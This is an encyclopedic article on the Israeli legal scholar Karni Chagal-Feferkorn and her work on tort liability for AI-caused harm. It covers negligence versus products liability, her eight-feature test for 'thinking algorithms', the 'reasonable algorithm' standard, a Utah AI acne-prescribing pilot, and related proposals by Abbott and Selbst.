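# Karni Chagal-Feferkorn: career and work on legal liability for harm caused by AI

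## Legal training, research at Haifa, and the tort law behind her question

Karni Chagal-Feferkorn is an Israeli legal scholar and attorney who studies who should pay when an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm. She has been an assistant professor of instruction at the University of South Florida (USF) since 2025. Her field is tort law, the rules under which someone who causes harm must compensate the victim, independent of any contract between them. Courts have long judged people by one set of tort rules and products by another. Her work starts with machines that fit neither category neatly, because they make decisions that a driver or a doctor used to make.

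She earned her first degrees, in law and economics, at the University of Haifa, and a master's degree (LL.M.) in law, science and technology at Stanford University. She then returned to Haifa for her doctorate. She is licensed to practice law in Israel, California and New York. Her USF profile, *Karni Chagal-Feferkorn*, also lists the title of Israel's National Debate Champion among her honors.

She is also a founding partner of Lexidale, a consultancy in comparative law and regulation, which means research into how different legal systems handle the same problem. Its clients, according to the University of Ottawa's *Karni Chagal-Feferkorn*, are governments, law firms and companies, and its subjects include technology and AI. (Anyone looking the firm up should know that Tel Aviv University's Shamgar Center, in *Dr. Karni Chagal-Feferkorn*, misspells it as "Lexicale".)

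### The doctorate and the two Haifa centers

Chagal-Feferkorn's doctoral research at Haifa was on "The Reasonable Algorithm", supervised by Niva Elkin-Koren, a scholar of copyright, innovation policy and AI governance. Elkin-Koren is a former dean of the Haifa law faculty and now a professor at Tel Aviv University. According to the Israel Institute's *Niva Elkin-Koren*, she was also the founding director of two research centers at Haifa. Chagal-Feferkorn had ties to both centers.

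The Haifa Center for Law and Technology, the older of the two, is based in the law faculty and describes itself as the first center in Israel devoted to the connection between law and technology. It teaches and does research, and intellectual property is one of its main interests. The University of Haifa later set up the Center for Cyber, Law and Policy with the National Cyber Bureau, which the Israeli government had created in 2011 to prepare the country for cyber threats, according to the university's *At the Intersection of Law, National Security, Civil Liberties & Technology*. The center's current *About The Center* lists the Israeli National Cyber Directorate as the government partner.

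When Chagal-Feferkorn published *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?* in the *Stanford Law & Policy Review* in 2019, she identified herself as a fellow of the Haifa Center for Law and Technology and credited the Center for Cyber, Law and Policy with supporting the research. The themes that the latter center offered to fund in its *Call for Proposals* (2017) included algorithmic decision-making, robot law, and liability and insurance in cybersecurity. Haifa graduate students could apply for up to 10,000 shekels in one track, and doctoral students from any accredited institution could apply for up to 60,000 in another. Every grant holder had to acknowledge the center in print. In her acknowledgment, Chagal-Feferkorn did not state how much she received or whether it came through that call. The center also lists her as principal investigator of a project with the same title as her doctorate.

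Her early work appears under the name Karni Chagal, including an abstract titled "I am an algorithm, not a product" in the Center for Cyber, Law and Policy's profile *Karni Chagal*. By 2019 she had turned that statement into a question, which suits the published article, where she argues that some algorithms should count as products. The label matters because of its legal consequences in court.

### Negligence and the reasonable person

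In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges rather than legislatures developed much of it, case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives it at least three purposes: to compensate people for wrongful injuries, to deter harmful conduct and to punish it.

The most common route to compensation is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. Suppose a barista who is chatting pulls the handle off the coffee machine while it is still under pressure and scalds a customer. To win, the customer must ordinarily prove that the barista owed her a duty of care, that he breached it, that she suffered an injury of a kind the law recognizes, and that the breach caused the injury. For causation, she must show that the burn would not have happened without his carelessness and that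 the link between them is direct enough, which usually means that he could reasonably have anticipated the harm.

Most of the argument in a negligence case is about breach. Chagal-Feferkorn writes in *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (2021) that a person is negligent if their conduct fell short of the standard of "the reasonable person". A clumsy barista who did his best can still lose, because the court doesn't lower the standard for his clumsiness. The standard does change with the person's role: motorists owe other road users reasonable care, while doctors, according to the Congressional Research Service, owe patients the care and prudence that prevail in the medical community. In either case, the court compares what a human being did in a particular situation with what a reasonable person in that position would have done.

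### Why products have their own rules

Now change the facts. The barista did everything right, and the boiler burst anyway.

For a long time the customer would have had little chance of recovering damages from the company that built the machine. When a local craftsman sold his work directly to the person who used it, the buyer could sue him under their contract. With factory production, a manufacturer sells coffee machines to a wholesaler, the wholesaler sells one to the café, and the customer's only contract is with the café, for a cappuccino. Lawyers call the missing relationship between customer and manufacturer privity of contract. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), an English court rejected the claim of a man injured when a mail coach collapsed because he had no contract with the defendant. The court reasoned that if he could sue, so could every passenger and passer-by, with "the most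 absurd and outrageous consequences".

American courts gave up the requirement in stages, and the landmark decisions came from the two states in which Chagal-Feferkorn is licensed. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court held that a carmaker owed a duty of care to the people who would use its cars, even if they had not bought from it. Victims still had to prove that the manufacturer had been careless. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), Justice Roger Traynor of the Supreme Court of California argued that they should not have to. He reasoned that consumers no longer had the means or the skill to check the soundness of what they bought, and that an injury could be an "overwhelming misfortune" for the victim, while the manufacturer could insure against it.

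Products liability grew out of this. Its rules hold makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products, even if they had no contract with the victim. It was originally largely strict liability, which does not require proof of fault. Under the Congressional Research Service's list, the scalded customer would have to show that the defendant sold the coffee machine and was in the business of selling such machines, that the machine was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused her burn. Chagal-Feferkorn cites a count of 42,789 products liability cases filed in the United States in 2017, more than that year's commercial, intellectual property, employment, antitrust, securities and bankruptcy cases combined.

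She traces these rules to two main aims, compensation and safety. A company that markets coffee machines to the public takes on a special responsibility for the people who use them, and its advertising has encouraged them to feel safe. It can also add a little to the price of every machine so that a customer who is burned doesn't bear the whole cost herself. As for safety, the manufacturer knows the boiler, can test it, and has a reason to spend money on improving it if it must pay damages when boilers burst. The law professors A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell dispute how well this incentive works, arguing that for many products market pressure and regulation already provide most of the incentive for safety, so lawsuits add little. Chagal-Feferkorn notes the dispute and assumes, for the sake of her argument, that liability generally makes products safer.

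Pursuing both aims can have a chilling effect, in which society loses useful technology because fear of liability deters people from making or using it. A manufacturer that must pay for every burn may stop making coffee machines, or make only slow, ugly and expensive ones. Much of the history of products liability since the 1960s is an argument about how much weight to give this concern.

### Three kinds of defect

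In most cases, then, the outcome depends on whether the product was "defective". The American Law Institute, a private body of legal experts, publishes Restatements, which are organized summaries of the law that often guide judges. Its 1998 products liability volume of the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* divides defects into three categories and sets a legal standard for each.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the manufacturer's design. For example, one coffee machine might leave the factory with a bad weld in its boiler, while thousands built from the same drawings work perfectly. In most states, the manufacturer is strictly liable for such defects, so it must pay even if it inspected its products as carefully as possible.

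A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan, so every unit made to that plan has it. For example, every machine might have sound welds but nothing to stop a user from removing the handle while there is still pressure behind it.

Failure to warn concerns hidden dangers. For example, pressure might remain for a minute after the pump stops, with no visible sign and no mention in the manual. The manufacturer is generally liable only for risks it knew about or a reasonable person should have known about, a standard very close to negligence.

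The Congressional Research Service presents products liability as a leading example of strict liability, a description that fits manufacturing defects such as a bad weld but fits missing warnings poorly. Design defects, the category that matters most for software, have moved from strict liability toward negligence. Because a coding error is in every copy of a program, unlike an assembly fault that spoils an occasional unit, Chagal-Feferkorn expects most harm done by decision-making algorithms to fall under design defect.

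### From consumer expectations to risk and utility

Courts used to decide design cases by the consumer expectations test, under which a product was defective if it was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would have expected. A café owner does not expect the handle of a coffee machine to fly off, so the machine fails the test. This was a form of strict liability because the victim did not have to prove that the designers were careless.

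The test is hard to apply to a bystander like the scalded customer, who may have had no expectations about the machine. It can also defeat claims over obvious dangers. If the machine has a bare hotplate on top, everybody expects it to burn, so a victim may lose even though a guard would have cost almost nothing. Expectations also belong more naturally to contract law, where the question is what a buyer was promised. Another worry was the chilling effect.

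Most states have therefore moved to the risk-utility test. Under this test, a design is defective if a feasible safer design would have prevented enough harm to outweigh its added expense plus any loss of the product's usefulness.

Suppose, for example, that one coffee machine in 10,000 burns somebody over its lifetime, and the average burn costs $20,000. The expected harm is then $2 per machine. A lock on the handle would prevent three burns out of four, saving $1.50 per machine. It would cost 60 cents to fit, plus 20 cents for the inconvenience of slowing the barista down slightly. Since $1.50 is more than 80 cents, the design without the lock is defective. A sealed steel cabinet would prevent every burn but add $40 to the price. It would save only 50 cents more than the lock, so the manufacturer may leave it out. Chagal-Feferkorn stresses that the law demands only the safest design whose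 costs do not exceed the value of the safety it adds, rather than the safest design possible.

Real cases seldom have such exact numbers. The parties argue over how likely the accident was, how bad the injuries would be, and whether the proposed fix would have worked. Price and appearance also matter. In *Turner v. General Motors* (1974), a Texas court reasoned that a carmaker creates no unreasonable risk by declining a change that adds little safety, makes the vehicle ugly and is very expensive.

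This makes design cases more like negligence cases again, because the court is judging whether somebody made a sensible choice. But the manufacturer made that choice while designing the product, perhaps years before the accident and with no particular victim in mind, whereas in the barista's case the court examined a few seconds at the counter.

### When the machine makes the decision

The division between negligence and products liability is easy to apply to a coffee machine. Negligence covers the barista's decision about when to pull the handle, while products liability covers defects in the boiler that heats the water.

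The law used to divide driving cases in the same way. If a motorist looks at a phone and hits a cyclist, the cyclist's lawyer has to show that a reasonable driver would have watched the road. If a driverless car hits the cyclist, there is no driver to judge by that standard, so under the traditional rules the lawyer must look for a defect, which in practice means hiring engineers to argue about whether a safer design was feasible. The same difference arises in medicine, where a physician or an algorithm can make the same wrong diagnosis. In the abstract of her Haifa project, Chagal-Feferkorn attributes this difference to a habit of treating algorithms as "mere tools" in human hands, and warns of anomalous results wherever a person and a machine could have caused the same harm.

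The second kind of case also becomes more frequent as machines take over more tasks. In the 2019 article, she gives a domestic example. A human cleaner who damages something is at fault, but when a robot vacuum in South Korea sucked up the hair of its owner, who was asleep on the floor, the only possible complaint was about a product.

But a machine cannot fall outside products liability just because it replaces a human being. Autopilots have flown aircraft for decades, and plaintiffs have brought ordinary products liability claims over them after crashes. Coffee machines also do work that people once did, and nobody proposes holding them to the standard of a reasonable person. Chagal-Feferkorn found that other scholars had proposed many special liability rules for "autonomous" or "sophisticated" systems but had said little about which systems those were. She asked when a machine's decision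 becomes enough like a driver's or a doctor's that a court should stop looking for a defect, and what the court should look for instead.

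## The 2019 test for when an algorithm should be treated as a product

Chagal-Feferkorn took up the first half of that question in *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?*. She uses the term "thinking algorithm" for a system that differs enough from a traditional product to warrant different liability rules. By 2019 many people agreed that such systems existed or soon would. The European Parliament had suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" that pay for the damage they do, and lawyers writing about IBM's Watson had compared it to a consulting physician and to a medical student. When other writers hinted at which machines qualified, they mostly relied on autonomy, which she thinks is the wrong measure.

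### The case against autonomy

The ability to adjust to its surroundings can't determine whether an algorithm should be treated as a product, because machines have long had that ability. Some windmills poured more grain onto the millstones as the wind rose, and nobody thinks they needed their own tort law. Other scholars had suggested asking whether a machine can replace a person, whether it outperforms the average expert, or whether it chooses its own means of completing a task. Chagal-Feferkorn treats all of these as aspects of autonomy.

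One difficulty is that engineers have several scales of autonomy, and they measure different things. Thomas Sheridan's has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the human. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades vehicles from 0 to 5 by how much of the driving they can do and in what conditions. A US Air Force laboratory's scale runs from a remotely piloted aircraft, through coordination among several aircraft, to full autonomy. Even on one scale, the same device's level can change with how it is used. A driver takes occasional suggestions from her GPS in her own neighborhood but tends to follow all its directions in a strange city.

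A machine can also be autonomous at one stage of a decision and not at another. A military drone might find possible targets without help, in changing weather, but still need a person's authorization to fire. A single autonomy score would not show this difference, while separate scores for every stage on every scale would leave a judge with a large matrix and no instructions for weighing its entries.

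The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, replaces a human cleaner, decides for itself which way to turn, and arguably cleans better than a person does. It looks fairly autonomous, yet it probably doesn't need a special liability regime.

Her last objection seems the most important. Even if a court could agree on a score for how independent a machine was, it still wouldn't know whether products liability would make such machines safer or get their victims compensated.

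### Harm without a defect

Before offering a replacement, she considers whether thinking algorithms might fall outside products liability because they consist of information. American courts had disagreed about whether information could be a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that an encyclopedia of mushrooms was not a product under products liability law, although it had misled a reader into eating poisonous ones. Other courts had applied products liability to faulty aeronautical charts, some of them citing mass production or the danger of an error. Thinking algorithms often have both features, so she expects that many would count as products.

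The harder problem is the word "defect". In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with the same disease, 99 will recover without treatment and one will die without it, but nobody can tell in advance which one. If the death counts as 100 units of harm and the side effects of each needless treatment count as 10, treating everyone causes 99 × 10 = 990 units of harm, while treating no one causes 100. A medical algorithm should therefore treat no one, even though one patient will die.

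That death does not prove the algorithm was defective, because it made the decision its users would want. The right decision can even cause harm in nearly every case. For example, one option might scratch 99 out of 100 patients, while the alternative kills one in 100. If a scratch counts as one unit of harm and a death as 100, the algorithm should choose the scratches, because they total 99 units.

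But a thinking algorithm can be defective too. She thinks a court would probably call this one defective if it had treated everybody, or had ignored available critical information in reaching its probabilities. And ordinary products also injure people without being defective, as when a tire bursts because its owner kept it too long despite a proper warning. She thinks the existing rules are still relevant, though she grants that harm without a defect is inherent in algorithms that work from probabilities, and that rules that don't start with a search for a defect might be more efficient.

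### The purposive test

Her alternative, "purposive interpretation", is to assess whether each feature of a system helps or hinders the aims of products liability. The more features hinder those aims, the stronger the case for calling the system a thinking algorithm and applying different rules to it.

The threat of damages makes a product safer only if its manufacturer can do something about the danger. The maker of a coffee machine can check that the liquid isn't too hot and that a child can't get an electric shock. Chagal-Feferkorn contrasts this with a "robo-doctor", an imaginary machine that completely replaces a physician. Its maker would have to prepare for every combination of medical history, current symptoms, local epidemics and staff shortages, and for false readings from other devices. New studies appear constantly, and somebody must decide which to believe. Doctors also disagree,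 so after an injury the patient's lawyer could usually find an expert who would have chosen another treatment. The maker could program the machine to consider every rare disease, but consultations might then take so long that patients would stop answering its questions and hospitals would stop buying it.

Her test also includes the chilling effect, although this is strictly a competing interest, not an aim of products liability. A company that cannot foresee its machine's decisions will find it hard to predict its legal costs, so it may raise the price or abandon the project. It may also make the machine more predictable without improving it, for example by preventing it from searching for useful data on its own. She worries most about machines that already outperform people, because patients lose more when such a machine is too expensive or too slow to use.

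Compensation is less straightforward. Insurers dislike risks they cannot estimate, so an unpredictable new system may be hard to insure, and its victims then have more need of a products liability claim. The system becomes easier to insure once insurers have enough statistics on its accidents, but that could take a long time for medical systems, whose harm may take years to appear.

However, a products liability claim does little for a victim if no lawyer will bring it. American injury lawyers typically take a share of the winnings, so they avoid cases that cost too much to prove. To show that a safer robot vacuum was feasible, a victim needs a coding expert. For a robo-doctor, she probably needs a physician as well, and the manufacturer will bring its own experts. The expense of proof therefore makes products liability a poor fit for systems that replace professional judgment.

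### Where the manufacturer loses control

Much of the test depends on how far a manufacturer can foresee and control what its system does. She examines this using the OODA loop, military strategist John Boyd's four stages of decision-making: observe, orient, decide and act. Even a power drill goes through all four in a primitive way. It detects that someone has pressed the button, checks the safety lock, starts and drills. But people have dictated every step, so the drill can surprise its maker only if something breaks.

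She then compares two old systems with two newer ones. Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between 1985 and 1987, and three of them died. Because of one bug, the machine did not register a dose change if the operator made it during the eight seconds the magnets took to set. She compares Therac-25 with a hypothetical future machine that studies past cases and works out the best dose for each patient by itself. She also compares an ordinary GPS navigator with Waze, an app that plans routes using live reports from other drivers.

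At the "observe" stage, Therac-25 used only the data its operator typed in. A learning machine might select which medical journals to draw on and collect facts that nobody thought relevant, such as the day of the week on which a patient left the hospital. Its maker cannot foresee what kinds of data it will collect, where it will find them or what they will contain. A GPS maker supplies the device's maps, while Waze depends on reports from strangers, some of whom may lie, for instance to keep traffic off their own street. But live reports also prevent some surprises, because Waze receives news of a closed road much sooner than a GPS with last year's maps.

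In the **orient** stage, the system weighs each piece of information. If the manufacturer sets the weights, it knows what the machine is doing, even when no human could do the arithmetic. The manufacturer loses control when the machine learns the weights from experience, as the new radiation machine would. Waze is much closer to the GPS here. Its maker wrote the rule by which it may give more weight to 300 reports of a jam on a quiet country road than to two reports at a busy intersection.

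**Decide.** The radiation machine might have to choose between a dose that works 90% of the time and does 3,000 units of harm when it fails, and one that works 80% of the time and does 1,000. The expected harm is 300 units for the first and 200 for the second, so the dose more likely to work does more harm on average. The machine may also assign 95% confidence to its figures for the first dose and only 70% to those for the second.

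The manufacturer can keep control by programming the machine to call a human whenever its confidence is low. In a trauma unit, though, the patient may die before the human arrives, and calling one makes little sense if the machine already performs better. Waze cannot wait for a human either, but it can use a slower route to avoid a road that might be dangerous.

The **act** stage makes little difference. Neither pair replaces a person at this stage, so Chagal-Feferkorn uses a surgical robot as her example and considers only how it carries out a movement after the decision has been made. The robot learns nothing at that point and, barring bugs, the manufacturer can foresee the result, as with any other product.

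### Eight features and four machines

At the end of the article, she turns this analysis into eight yes-or-no questions and applies them to four machines. A plus sign means the machine has a feature that makes products liability work less well, a question mark means the answer is unclear, and a blank means no.

| Feature | Roomba | Autopilot | Autonomous vehicle | Robo-doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
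| Success rates are not measurable | | | | |
| Responsible for more than two OODA stages | | | + | + |
| Chooses what type of information to collect | | | ? | + |
| Chooses its sources of information | | | | + |
| Sources of information are dynamic | | | | + |
| Replaces professionals in a complex field | | ? | ? | + |
| Makes life-and-death decisions | | + | + | + |
| Must decide in real time | | + | + | ? |
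| **Total** | **0** | **2 and one ?** | **3 and two ?** | **6 and one ?** |

The fewer plus signs a machine has, the stronger the case for keeping it under products liability. The Roomba therefore stays under products liability, and the robo-doctor is the best candidate for other rules.

None of the four machines gets a plus in the first row, because accidents and deaths can be counted for each. The question would matter more for an algorithm that advises on bail, because a court can count the released defendants who broke the rules but not the jailed defendants who would have followed them.

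### How well the test works

The test convincingly separates a Roomba from a robot physician, but few people would need a test to tell them apart. At the start of the article, she raises a harder case, asking why the law has always treated autopilots as products when autonomous vehicles now seem to need something else. Her scoring gives the autopilot two pluses and one question mark, and the autonomous vehicle three pluses and two question marks. If the autopilot's question mark became a plus and the vehicle's two became blanks, both would score three. She gives no number at which a product becomes a thinking algorithm, so even a firm score of three would not determine how to classify them.

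Chagal-Feferkorn also does not weight the features, so the power to kill people adds only one plus sign. A machine can get several for what is nearly one ability, because one that chooses its own sources will often choose its own types of information too, and both choices help it qualify as responsible for the observe stage.

The table's treatment of unpredictability is a bigger problem. In her discussion, unpredictability counts against products liability where safety is concerned, but in favor of products liability where victims cannot rely on insurance. The table has no row for insurance, and a plus always counts against products liability, so a reader who only adds up the signs will miss the insurance argument she made a few pages earlier. The table also has no row for a machine's superiority to humans, although she relies on that in discussing both safety and the chilling effect.

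Chagal-Feferkorn concedes that the table is neither exhaustive nor conclusive, that it rests on many assumptions about how the machines work, and that one type of autopilot might score differently from another. She also notes that some features have more than one effect, and that the effect can change over time. She says the analysis doesn't settle which systems should be subject to products liability, and she recommends using it when the features clearly point one way.

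That is a modest claim, and it fits the "rules of thumb" she had promised in an early project summary for the Center for Cyber, Law and Policy. Her test also has an advantage over the autonomy scales. A court can learn very little from a middling autonomy score, but a middling result on her test at least comes with a list of reasons why products liability might fail, which is probably more useful than the total.

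Even a clear result would not be enough to decide the matter, because a court should abandon products liability only if it has something better. Her article leaves out that comparison. She addresses both issues in *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law of Algorithms*, edited by Barfield. *When Do Algorithmic Tortfeasors that Caused Damage Warrant Unique Legal Treatment?* (Chagal-Feferkorn, 2020) returns to the question of which algorithms should be treated as products (a "tortfeasor" is someone who commits a tort). Her next chapter is about applying a standard of reasonableness to algorithms.

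Like Chagal-Feferkorn, Beckers and Teubner (2023) reject a single liability regime for all algorithms in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, but they sort the cases by type of machine behavior. Evans and Pasquale, in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software*, focus on whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a piece of medical software. If it does, the software seemingly has the status of a medical product. Under that approach, even a robo-doctor could be a product, regardless of its score on Chagal-Feferkorn's test.

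### A prescribing AI in Utah

In October 2026, Utah approved a one-year pilot of Nolla Health's AI, which writes first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). An adult patient fills in a questionnaire and scans her face with her phone. The system then proposes a treatment. It can propose only topical treatments and, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), must choose from preapproved options.

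Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, with up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews each one afterwards. Later, doctors check only a sample. The company says it can move to the next stage only with the state's written approval, 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, and no serious adverse events (ABC News, *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah*, 2026).

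This system does part of a doctor's job but would score very differently from the robo-doctor. The scoring is this reference's own, based on those public descriptions. The system gets a plus for replacing professionals in a complex field. It gets none for choosing its information, because the company fixed the questionnaire and the scan, and none for dynamic sources, because the treatments come from an approved list. Mild acne is not life-threatening, and nobody needs a decision within seconds. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients have weekly check-ins, so failures should be fairly easy to measure. Even if the system learned how to read the scans and choose among the treatments, that would make two OODA stages, and a plus requires more than two.

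The total is one, lower than the autopilot's. By her test, an injured patient's claim would fit comfortably within products liability. The result shows that the test depends on how a company builds and restricts a machine, and hardly at all on the job title of the person it replaces.

On November 24, 2026, Utah's AI policy office posted a draft law on clinical AI, described in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The draft sorts systems by how much a clinician reviews before the system acts, which is close to one of the autonomy scales that Chagal-Feferkorn rejected, and it has the weakness she saw in them. Nolla's software would seem to fall into one class while doctors approve each prescription in advance and into another once they check afterwards, even though the software itself need not have changed.

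The draft would hold the company responsible as a health care provider and would not protect it from malpractice claims, which are negligence claims against professionals. For now, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla lets physically injured users seek any remedy under laws that the agreement does not waive or modify, but it is uncertain which remedy that would be. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello discussed an earlier Utah pilot, in which another company's AI renews prescriptions. She said it was unclear whether that company would bear a prescribing doctor's normal responsibility, and that the courts had not settled this mainly because nobody had yet asked them to.

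## The reasonable algorithm: judging a machine's decision as negligence law judges a person's

Chagal-Feferkorn had proposed an alternative to looking for a defect before her 2019 test. In *The Reasonable Algorithm*, published in the University of Illinois *Journal of Law, Technology and Policy* in 2018, she argued that courts should ask whether the machine's decision was reasonable, as they do with a driver's or a doctor's. She developed the idea in a handbook chapter in 2020 and in a longer article in 2021.

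### Two crashes, two kinds of lawsuit

She starts from the anomaly that a human driver and a driverless car can cause the same crash but face different rules. The difference can hurt either the victim or the carmaker. Suppose each car turns left in heavy rain and breaks a cyclist's leg. The driverless car's victim may not find a lawyer, because the compensation for a broken leg wouldn't justify the cost of proving a defect. But if the law made the carmaker pay without proof of fault, the company would owe damages for some crashes that a careful human driver could have caused without owing anything.

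Chagal-Feferkorn modeled her proposed standard on two existing ones, the "reasonable person" and the "reasonable professional". A driverless car would presumably be judged by something like the first and a diagnostic system by something like the second. She found that other writers had discussed how such a standard might promote safety, but had not worked through the general idea of judging a non-human by reasonableness. Most who mentioned that idea did so in passing and rejected it.

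### What it means for an algorithm to be unreasonable

Calling an algorithm unreasonable sounds odd, because software has no money to pay damages and a court can't shame it into being more careful.

The law already treats whose conduct fell short and who pays as separate questions, though. When a physician employed by a hospital overlooks an obvious heart attack, the court asks what a reasonable physician would have done. If she fell short of that, the hospital generally has to pay, even if it hired, trained and supervised her with great care. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. Similarly, a court could find that a diagnostic algorithm made an unreasonable decision and make the company that supplied it pay.

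The parallel is incomplete because the physician has her own reasons to be careful. The patient can also sue her personally, and she may lose her license. With an algorithm, any incentive to be careful has to act on the company.

The court also does not need to know what, if anything, was going on inside the machine. Negligence law makes no allowance for a barista's clumsiness, and a person's history of erratic behavior does not excuse their next accident. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) applies the same principle to AI models, whose well-known tendency to behave erratically should not excuse them or the people responsible for them.

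A reasonableness standard would examine the machine's decision, given the information the system had at the time, whereas the risk-utility test examines the engineers' choice of design. Like the careful hospital, a company would have to pay if its system made an unreasonable decision, even if its engineers had been careful.

### From whether to how

The chapter *Tort Law* (2020) places the idea in a longer history. Since the Industrial Revolution, machines have hurt people through malfunction, poor design or misuse, and courts have dealt with the damage through general negligence and products liability. The chapter is mainly about negligence, in particular the reasonable person standard. Courts were therefore already applying negligence law to machine accidents, but the conduct they judged used to be a person's, such as an operator's leaving a guard off.

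In the draft of her next article, dated April 2020, Chagal-Feferkorn wrote that several scholars had by then proposed a "reasonable algorithm" standard. They had not addressed how a court would apply one or what the court should examine.

*How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (2021) examines how negligence law's reasonableness standard could apply to self-learning algorithms, a narrower group than the "algorithmic decision-makers" Chagal-Feferkorn wrote about in 2018. She compares their strengths and weaknesses with those of humans and concludes that the standard is generally compatible with them. She then proposes a concrete version for courts and other decision-makers that allows for the differences between human and algorithmic decisions. She intends it to promote safety and compensation without discouraging people from developing and using beneficial technology.

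A reasonableness standard could, in principle, do all of this. The company pays when its system decides badly, so it has a reason to improve the system. The victim can challenge the decision without first designing a better product. And the company doesn't pay for every injury, which matters for systems that work from probabilities. The algorithm that chose 99 scratches over one death made the right choice, and a court could say so. The people with the scratches would then get nothing, because negligence law doesn't compensate victims of reasonable decisions.

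The difficulty is in deciding how much to allow for the differences between people and machines.

### A missed diagnosis

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses software to read lung scans, with no radiologist checking the results. The software reports that a 45-year-old woman's scan is clear. Eight months later, her doctors find a tumor that has spread and that was already visible on the first scan.

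Under products liability, the patient's lawyer would have to show that a feasible change to the software would have caught the tumor and been worth its cost. Under a reasonableness standard, the question would be whether the software's answer of "clear" was reasonable given the patient's scan and medical history. The lawyer could ask radiologists what they see in the scan, as in an ordinary malpractice case, and might never need to examine the code.

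But should the court hold the software to the same standard as a radiologist? The software doesn't get tired at the end of a shift, and it may have been trained on more scans than any radiologist will see in a career. So perhaps it should catch a faint shadow that a reasonable radiologist might miss. On the other hand, a radiologist might hear the patient coughing in the corridor, and the software wouldn't have that information if nobody entered it.

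The outcome of a case can depend on which comparison is used. Suppose that among 100 patients with tumors, competent radiologists would find the tumor in 80 and the software finds it in 90. Almost any radiologist would have seen the tumor in four of the ten patients the software misses.

If the company were strictly liable for missed tumors, it would pay all ten patients. If the court compares each decision with what a reasonable radiologist would have done, the company pays four. If the standard is instead a rival program that would have found seven of the ten, the company pays seven. If the court asks only whether the software is safer than people overall, the company may pay nobody. Mark Geistfeld made a proposal of this last kind, suggesting that there might be no liability for an autonomous vehicle at least twice as safe as human drivers (reported in Choi, *AI Malpractice*, 2024). The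 software in this example misses half as many tumors as the radiologists, so it would just meet that threshold.

The four patients' cases are hard because the software is better than the doctors it replaced, yet a doctor would almost certainly have diagnosed each of the four. A court that looked only at the overall record would deny them compensation for an error that would have been malpractice in a human, while one that looked only at the four errors would make the company pay without crediting the extra tumors its software found. Because the phrase "reasonable algorithm" leaves this open, any workable version of the standard has to specify which approach courts should use.

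### Abbott's reasonable computer

Abbott (2018) made a similar proposal in *The Reasonable Computer*, but for a different reason. His main concern is that tort law may slow the adoption of machines that are safer than people, because people are usually liable only for negligence, while suppliers of machines are likely to be strictly liable.

In a hypothetical example, a taxi company's human drivers have 100 crashes a year and are careless in 40 of them, so the company pays damages for 40. If it switched to driverless taxis, there would be only 60 crashes, but the supplier would be strictly liable for all 60 and would add that cost to the taxis' price. The safer fleet would therefore cost more in damages.

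Abbott would therefore let a supplier escape strict liability by showing that its autonomous machine is safer than a reasonable person. The court would then judge the computer's act instead of its design, and the supplier would still pay if the act was negligent. In the scan example, the company would qualify for the negligence test because its software outperforms radiologists overall, but it could still lose the four cases in which the software missed something obvious. That seems a sensible way to use both comparisons.

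His argument is weaker where liability isn't really strict. Most US states apply the risk-utility test to design defects, so the driverless fleet's supplier would not automatically pay for all 60 crashes. He also identifies the relevant machines by whether they control how they complete their tasks, much as the law distinguishes an independent contractor from an employee. Such control is one of the measures of autonomy that Chagal-Feferkorn rejected in 2019.

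In the more radical half of his article, Abbott proposes judging human defendants by what a computer would have done, once computers are safer than people and practical to use in their place. A motorist who braked as fast as humanly possible might still have to pay, because a computer would have stopped in time. People could still drive, but they would bear the legal risk. Eventually computers would also be judged against other computers, as in the version of the scan case where the company pays seven patients.

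He points out that 94% of crashes involve human error and that more than 37,000 people a year were dying on American roads, so the potential gain is large. The rule would be harsh on someone who can't afford the safer car, but negligence law has always been harsh on people who do their best but still fall short of its standard.

### When the machine only advises

Both proposals assume that the machine makes the decision. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, objects that most AI makes a recommendation, and a doctor, financial adviser or driver decides what to do with it. His premise that AI is primarily a tool is close to the habit of thought that Chagal-Feferkorn blames for the anomaly.

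He has a moral reason for this starting point. If liability moves to the manufacturer whenever a machine is involved, professionals could escape their duty of care by buying a more advanced computer. That should worry anyone who thinks negligence is about personal responsibility, though it might not bother someone who cares only about preventing accidents.

However, he is not optimistic about the alternative. Suppose a radiologist now reviews the lung scan, with the software advising her. The software is useful because it finds patterns she can't see, and for the same reason she often can't tell when it is wrong. Her attention is also limited, so she may not be able to check a stream of recommendations properly. Somebody may have tampered with the software. Its errors may also affect some groups of patients more than others, which can't be seen from a single case.

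If she could not have prevented the harm by taking more care, she wasn't negligent, and the patient loses. Selbst fears that this will become routine, and that AI may reduce injuries but leave the remaining victims with no one they can successfully sue. Negligence law normally adapts to a new technology as courts get used to it, but he doubts that it will here, because companies are secretive, the technology changes quickly, and what counts as careful use depends so much on the setting. He thinks legislation would at least have to require AI that people can inspect and interpret.

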